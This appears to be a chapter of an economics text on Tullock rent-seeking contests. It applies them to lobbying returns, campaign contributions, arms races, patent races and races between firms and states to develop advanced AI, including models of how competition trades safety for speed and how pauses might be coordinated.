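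Their most extreme case is sugar. The House of Representatives passed the sugar subsidy in 1985 by 267 votes to 146, but an earlier estimate by Stratmann implied that it would have failed by 203 to 210 without the industry's contributions. The industry had given $192,000 and gained more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for each dollar it contributed.

Legal limits don't explain why firms gave so little. Companies and other groups donated through political action committees, which could give a candidate up to $10,000 per election cycle. Only 4 per cent of these contributions were at or near the limit, and 40 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies had no committee.

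Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most campaign contributions are more like donations to charity than investments. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in contributions that averaged $115, too little for a donor to expect a law in return. They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change how legislators vote. Three quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. In their own analysis, the effect disappeared once they compared each legislator's votes only with his or her own votes at other times.

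If that is right, the sugar industry's $192,000 did not buy the subsidy, and the $26,000 was not a return on that money. But these figures cover only contributions, and firms also pay lobbyists to press their case with officials.

### The returns to lobbying

Large returns to lobbying would not by themselves contradict Tullock's model, in which the average return can be well above the return on the last dollar. If p is a contestant's chance of winning when it stops spending, its best effort is V·r·p(1−p). Its expected winnings are V·p, so on average each dollar brings in

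1/(r(1−p))

In a lottery, two equal rivals each win an average of $2 for every dollar they spend, and a contestant who wins nine times in ten averages $10. Two equal rivals also average $10 if r is 0.2, because the first dollars spent then provide most of the chance of winning.

Several estimates of the return on lobbying are consistent with the Tullock formula. De Figueiredo and Silverman, in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, studied sums that Congress sets aside for named universities. Lobbying earned a university roughly nothing if no member of the relevant spending committees represented it. If one of its state's senators sat on the Senate committee, the average return was $11 to $17 per dollar. In a lottery, this would mean that the well-connected university wins more than nine times in ten. Economists who studied the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009–10 used a prediction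 market to infer how the bill would affect each firm's value, and estimated that lobbying returned more than 400 per cent on average.

The sugar figure is so large that the formula is implausible. With r = 1, $192,000 would have been the best amount for the industry to spend only if its opponents were spending about $7.

Other studies find that lobbying and profit are correlated, without showing that one causes the other. JEPP Online's *Does it pay to lobby?* (2020) reports that, among more than 700 firms lobbying in the European Union, those that spent more had higher profits. *The Market for Political Influence* finds that American firms that lobbied received $63 in federal contracts for every dollar they spent on lobbying between 2008 and 2014. But big contractors have more reason to lobby, and the $63 includes the cost of doing the work. Only profit above the normal rate is rent. If that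 were one dollar in twenty, the rent would be about $3 for each dollar spent on lobbying.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying a sudden political change. Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016 ended American participation in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* finds that firms that had lobbied for the agreement lost 1.68 per cent of their share price. This shows that the firms had something at stake, but it is weaker evidence of what their lobbying had achieved, since the firms that stood to gain most from the agreement were the most likely to lobby for it.

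Other evidence suggests that lobbying does not bring large and lasting gains. *Is Lobbying Valuable* matches lobbying reports published by the US Senate with the accounts of listed companies from 1998 to 2015. Firms that lobbied were larger and more profitable, and they were already larger in the year they started lobbying. But lobbying was associated with a lower market value relative to assets.

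### Why outlays might be small

Tullock's favourite explanation for low spending on lobbying was political accountability. Hillman and Ursprung (2016) defend it in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*. Voters would punish open gifts to an industry, so governments disguise them, as with Tullock's nearly empty buses, or use a tariff instead of a subsidy that would appear in the budget. Much of the cost to the public never reaches the industry, which therefore has a smaller prize to fight for. Waste can then be large even when spending on lobbying is low.

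This answer implies that people fight harder over rents where rulers aren't accountable to voters. That is difficult to test because governments that hand out rents have little reason to collect the data. Researchers have instead counted lawyers, or the expensive restaurants and golf courses in capital cities. Hillman and Ursprung call such evidence limited and impressionistic.

Tullock's second answer was free-riding. Suppose two industries of 20 equal firms each want opposite versions of a rule, and each industry would gain $100 million from getting its version. Each firm would gain only $5 million, and would rather let the others in its industry pay. In a lottery, the two industries then spend $2.5 million in total, compared with $50 million if each industry were a single firm.

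Free-riding can therefore shrink spending a great deal, but it doesn't apply to a firm lobbying for its own contract. It would explain the sugar figures only if each side had about 6,500 equal members, all deciding alone, and the sugar money came through committees that pool contributions. The laboratory evidence doesn't help Tullock here either. Sheremeta reports that groups overspend even more than individuals do, and that larger groups usually win more often, even when the theory predicts the opposite. Students in a small group may feel a loyalty that sugar growers don't, but group members evidently don't always free-ride.

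A contest between unequal rivals fits some cases better. The sugar programme cost American consumers about $1.1 billion a year, but that was roughly $4 per person, too little to make lobbying against it worthwhile. The industry therefore faced almost no organised opposition and needed to spend very little. The university results fit as well, since institutions without a friend on the committee have no reason to lobby. Buzard, Canen and Saiegh (2025) find that the returns to lobbying are highly skewed and diminish quickly, so few firms expect to gain enough to justify it. In Tullock's model, this resembles a low exponent combined with large advantages for a few contestants, both of which reduce total spending.

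The last possibility is that firms spend much more than the records show. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists charitable gifts, political connections, anonymous political spending, public campaigns and the mobilisation of employees as other routes to influence. *Long-Term Political Connections and the Returns to Corporate Lobbying* (Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina, 2026) finds that firms lobby the committees whose members they have helped to elect, and follow those legislators to new topics when they change committee. Dividing the gain from one year's lobbying by that year's lobbying spending then exaggerates the return, because the firm has been paying for the relationship for years.

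### Laboratory and field

Some of the contrast between students who overspend and firms that spend little may be real. Experimenters usually give subjects the money they spend, and Sheremeta reports that people spend less when they have to earn it first. Experimenters also put subjects in the contest, whereas firms can stay out of lobbying, and most do. Firms that meet the same rivals for years can also reach an understanding to spend less. In one experiment, pairs of contestants who could talk to each other usually agreed to spend almost nothing.

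But the contrast also comes from what researchers can measure. In the laboratory, they can compare all of the effort with the true prize. When they study lobbying, they often count only the recorded effort and use the full value of a contract or programme as the prize, which overstates it. Both errors make the share of the prize spent on lobbying look too small. Hillman and Long point out that nobody can say how much of a rent people wasted without knowing both the rent and the resources they used to pursue it. Successful firms don't want to reveal this information, since they prefer to credit their success to competence.

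Suppose firms report spending $10 million on lobbying for contracts worth $1 billion, or 1 per cent of the contracts' value. If only $100 million of that value is rent, and the firms spent another $40 million that nobody recorded, they used up half of the rent, as two equal rivals in Tullock's lottery would. If the unrecorded spending was $110 million, they used up 120 per cent of the rent, about the same share as four students in a laboratory contest.

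## Arms races and AI races as contests

In an arms race, the effort is weapons and the prize is whatever two countries dispute, such as an oilfield on their border. Tullock's rule can give each country's chance of winning a war, or its share of the oil in a settlement that reflects their relative strength. An arms race can waste resources even without a war, because two countries with equal arsenals split the oil evenly, as they would have done with no weapons.

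### Disarmament

If the oilfield is worth 100 to each country and Tullock's lottery applies, each spends 25, as in the basic contest. Mutual disarmament is not an equilibrium for any exponent r above zero, because either country could win the whole oilfield from an unarmed rival with a single rifle.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called this a crucial flaw, because countries do sometimes live in peace and sometimes submit without a fight. In his alternative, the odds depend on the difference between the two efforts. If the countries spend x and y, the first wins with probability

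1/(1 + e^(−k(x−y)))

where k measures how much a lead counts. With k = 0.04, a lead of 10 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning, whether the efforts are 10 and 0 or 110 and 100.

If both countries disarm under this rule, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. A country that starts to arm at first raises its chance by k/4 per unit, or one percentage point. That gain is worth 1, the same as the unit costs, and later units add less. Spending 10, for example, would raise the country's expected winnings by only 9.87. Neither country gains by arming, so disarmament is an equilibrium. This holds as long as the prize is worth no more than 4/k, which is 100 here. If the oilfield were worth 120, the first unit of arms would bring in 1.20, and disarmament would no longer be an equilibrium.

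Under Hirshleifer's rule, one side may also choose to spend nothing. If the oilfield is worth 400 to one country and 100 to the other, the first spends 65.8 and the second spends nothing. The second still expects 6.7 per cent of the oil, worth 6.7 to it, because a victor rarely takes everything. In Tullock's lottery, the second country would spend 16 and net only 4. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun extend the analysis to many rivals and find that at most one of them arms when chance plays a large enough part.

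For the same oilfield worth 100 to each side, the ratio rule predicts that the countries together spend half its value, while the difference rule predicts that they spend nothing. Hirshleifer thought the ratio rule suited open battlefields and full information, and the difference rule suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors, though these are loose guides. The difference rule also implies, oddly, that ten extra tanks raise a side's chance of winning by the same amount whether both armies otherwise have ten thousand tanks or none.

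Both rules take the prize as given, but countries that build weapons give up producing other things. In models that include this trade-off, the countries fight partly over their own output. *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) finds that such models tend to predict relatively more spending on the fight than the basic rent-seeking model does. Hausken points out in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* that a new country adds output as well as another claimant, whereas a new lobbyist only adds a claimant to a fixed rent.

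In theory, allies spend less because each benefits from what the other spends. Linster, Slate and Waller tested this in *Consolidation of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* with students in groups of three, two of whom were partners against the third. When the partners' interests were more closely aligned, total spending fell from 57 to 43 units of experimental money, compared with predictions of 59 and 47. The usual overspending did not appear, but the comparison rests on two sessions of 18 people each.

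### Why a research race resembles a lottery

Two laboratories are looking for the same breakthrough. Laboratory A's effort gives it a 3 per cent chance of success per month for as long as the search lasts, and laboratory B's gives it 1 per cent. In any moment too short for both to succeed, the breakthrough is three times as likely to come from A as from B. A's chance of being first is therefore three quarters, which is its share of the total effort.

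If two laboratories make breakthroughs at constant rates x and y, the laboratory with rate x wins with probability x/(x+y). If each rate is effort raised to the power r, this is Tullock's general rule. Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979) models a race of this kind. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that the race is strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest if the firms are patient, meaning that they care about winning the prize but not about when they get it.

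In this race, unlike in lobbying, effort also brings the breakthrough forward. A alone would take 33 months on average, and the two together take 25. Society gets the invention eight months earlier because of B's work, while B gets a one-in-four chance of the whole patent. *Distributional Competition* (2026) identifies this gap as the main reason private and social incentives differ in patent races. In Loury's model, firms duplicate each other's work and too many of them enter. Some of the effort is therefore wasted, but how much depends on the value to society of having the invention eight months earlier.

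A patent race resembles a lottery only if past research doesn't affect today's chance of success. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) criticize this assumption because it means nobody can pull ahead. They let the chance of success grow with experience, and assumed that two firms would expect to lose money if both stayed to the end. Even a tiny head start then makes the second firm quit immediately if it has no way to overtake. If it can overtake, for instance by finishing an early stage first, it may stay and compete.

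### Speed and safety

In models of AI races, developers also choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety, and a disaster would destroy the prize for everyone. The waste then includes the chance that nobody gets the prize.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of an AI race as a contest. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins for certain, unlike in a Tullock contest. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose capabilities also range from 0 to 1, and teams consider losing as bad as disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If everyone knows, the risk rises to 67 and 83 per cent, because a leader who can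 see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

A similar trade-off works with Tullock's lottery. The following numbers are an illustration and don't estimate any real risk. Each of n firms puts a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to s, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability s. With a prize of 100 and rivals whose shares add up to T, a firm expects

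100·s(1−s)/(s+T)

More speed improves the firm's chance of winning but reduces the chance that the prize survives. The two effects balance when (1−2s)(s+T) = s(1−s). If all the firms choose the same s, then T = (n−1)s, and the condition becomes n(1−2s) = 1−s. The solution is

s = (n−1)/(2n−1)

Two firms therefore run a 33 per cent risk of disaster and three run a 40 per cent risk. The risk approaches 50 per cent as more join. If two firms both cut their speed to 5 per cent, each firm's expected gain would rise from 33.3 to 47.5, but either could then raise its own to 64 by going up to 20 per cent alone.

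So far a firm has minded disaster no more than losing. Now suppose that a disaster also costs every firm 100, whoever causes it. By the same method, s becomes (n−1)/(3n−1):

| Firms | Risk if disaster only destroys the prize | Expected gain of each | Risk if disaster also costs each firm 100 | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33.3 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 40% | 20 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 43% | 14.3 | 27% | −9.1 |
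| 10 | 47% | 5.3 | 31% | −24.1 |

With four firms, each expects to lose 9.1, but none wants to leave. A firm that put nothing into speed could not win and would still lose about 27 on average from disasters its rivals caused. In Tullock's original contest, a firm that stayed out would lose nothing.

### The number of firms and their resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same pattern in a fuller model. Firms compete to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it towards speed and raises the existential risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school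 where two of the three work, presents this as one explanation of why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. When there are few firms, they put enough of the extra resources into safety that the risk falls, but above a critical number of firms the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous.

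A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) used Tullock's rule and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about adding firms, finding that two rivals can be the worst case. In its model, every player ends up with a version of the technology, and the most reckless player determines the risk for all. Cutting safety strengthens a player's version, but a small advantage changes the odds of winning less when there are more rivals, so each has less reason to cut safety. Whether a merger between AI companies would reduce risk therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes only from the winner's system or from any company's.

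### When rivals stop

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why such a pause is hard to arrange. In their model, two firms each advance their technology until they choose to stop, and they can't restart. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends once both firms have stopped, but their profits continue. In the main example, Tullock's rule divides those profits between the firms.

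Suppose two firms divide a fixed market in proportion to the technology each has developed, and development carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster per month. After 10 months, one more month of work by one firm alone would raise its share from 50 to 52.4 per cent. That would increase its profits by nearly 5 per cent, which is worth a 2 per cent risk of losing everything. After 25 months, another month alone would add only 2 per cent to profits, so a firm that sees its rival stop will stop as well. Both firms know this, so neither continues past month 25. By then the chance of disaster has reached 39 per cent.

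This result requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops. If the news takes too long, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and both may keep going until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. In their example, each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

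At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection helps again once it is fast enough. Armstrong and colleagues' model has a different problem, which is that information about capabilities makes a close race more dangerous. An inspector who could confirm that a company had stopped training without revealing how advanced its models were would avoid this second problem.

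### How much racing speeds things up

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of competition using a model of a "takeoff", the period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent.

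Most of this comparison comes from assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research. Only the figures for the common rule are results. Gan calculates that impatience and the laboratories' neglect of the danger to each other explain only a small part of the assumed speed, and then sets the contest's strength to explain the rest, rather than measuring it. No value for the strength can explain the rest if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months.

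The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on the assumed danger and the method of accounting. Removing the contest first closes over 90 per cent of the gap. Averaging over both orders of removal gives 65 per cent, or 44 per cent when the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit is lost. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace, though real releases are late and incomplete. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the race to stay as fast, because each laboratory still gains as much from getting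 ahead as before.

### An experiment with an AI race

None of these models shows how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play one in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

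Both hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often with a maximum risk of 90 per cent as with 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and that players who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

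The evidence that a player's position mattered is weak. After a round in which both players had played safe, the effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction. The opponent's last move had a much clearer effect.

If the effect of falling behind is real, it differs from the effect in Tullock's contest, where a weaker player cuts back. One likely reason is that catching up in the experiment brought extra money immediately, while the risk mattered only to players who won or tied. The setback also never hurt the opponent, so the experiment gives little evidence about how people would treat a shared disaster.

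### Value, shared prizes and coordination

One objection to calling an AI race wasteful is that the research is useful, as in Tullock's patent race. Gan leaves out both what customers gain from better models and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the laboratories, so 69 months is the best pace for the laboratories but not necessarily for society.

There may also be several winners. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. In the illustration above, if the losing firm gets half as much as the winner whenever disaster is avoided, the risk with two firms falls from 33 to 20 per cent. Each firm is less willing to take risks to win because it would still gain something by losing safely. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same logic to argue that firms should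 promise to give away much of any enormous profit. In their extension of Armstrong's model, this promise makes firms choose more safety and often leaves them better off.

Another objection is that the race may be a coordination problem. People often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that this holds only when the risk of disaster is low. Suppose winning is worth W, disaster costs D, and whoever builds the technology causes a disaster with probability q. A country whose rival pauses expects (1−q)W − qD from racing and zero from pausing, so it prefers to pause when q is greater than W/(W+D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a rival that has paused can't win.

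Above the threshold, both sides pausing is an equilibrium. So is both sides racing, because if one country races, the other faces the danger anyway and might as well try to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two states, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are close rivals and a catastrophe would do relatively little harm, each races whatever the other does. As the harm from a catastrophe grows, each will pause if it trusts the other to, and eventually each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

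Both views are consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which competition is the main problem when risk is low and coordination is the main problem when it is high. But the two sides also have to agree on how high the risk is. Suppose both think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. The less worried country will race even if its rival pauses, and the more worried one, expecting this, will race too.
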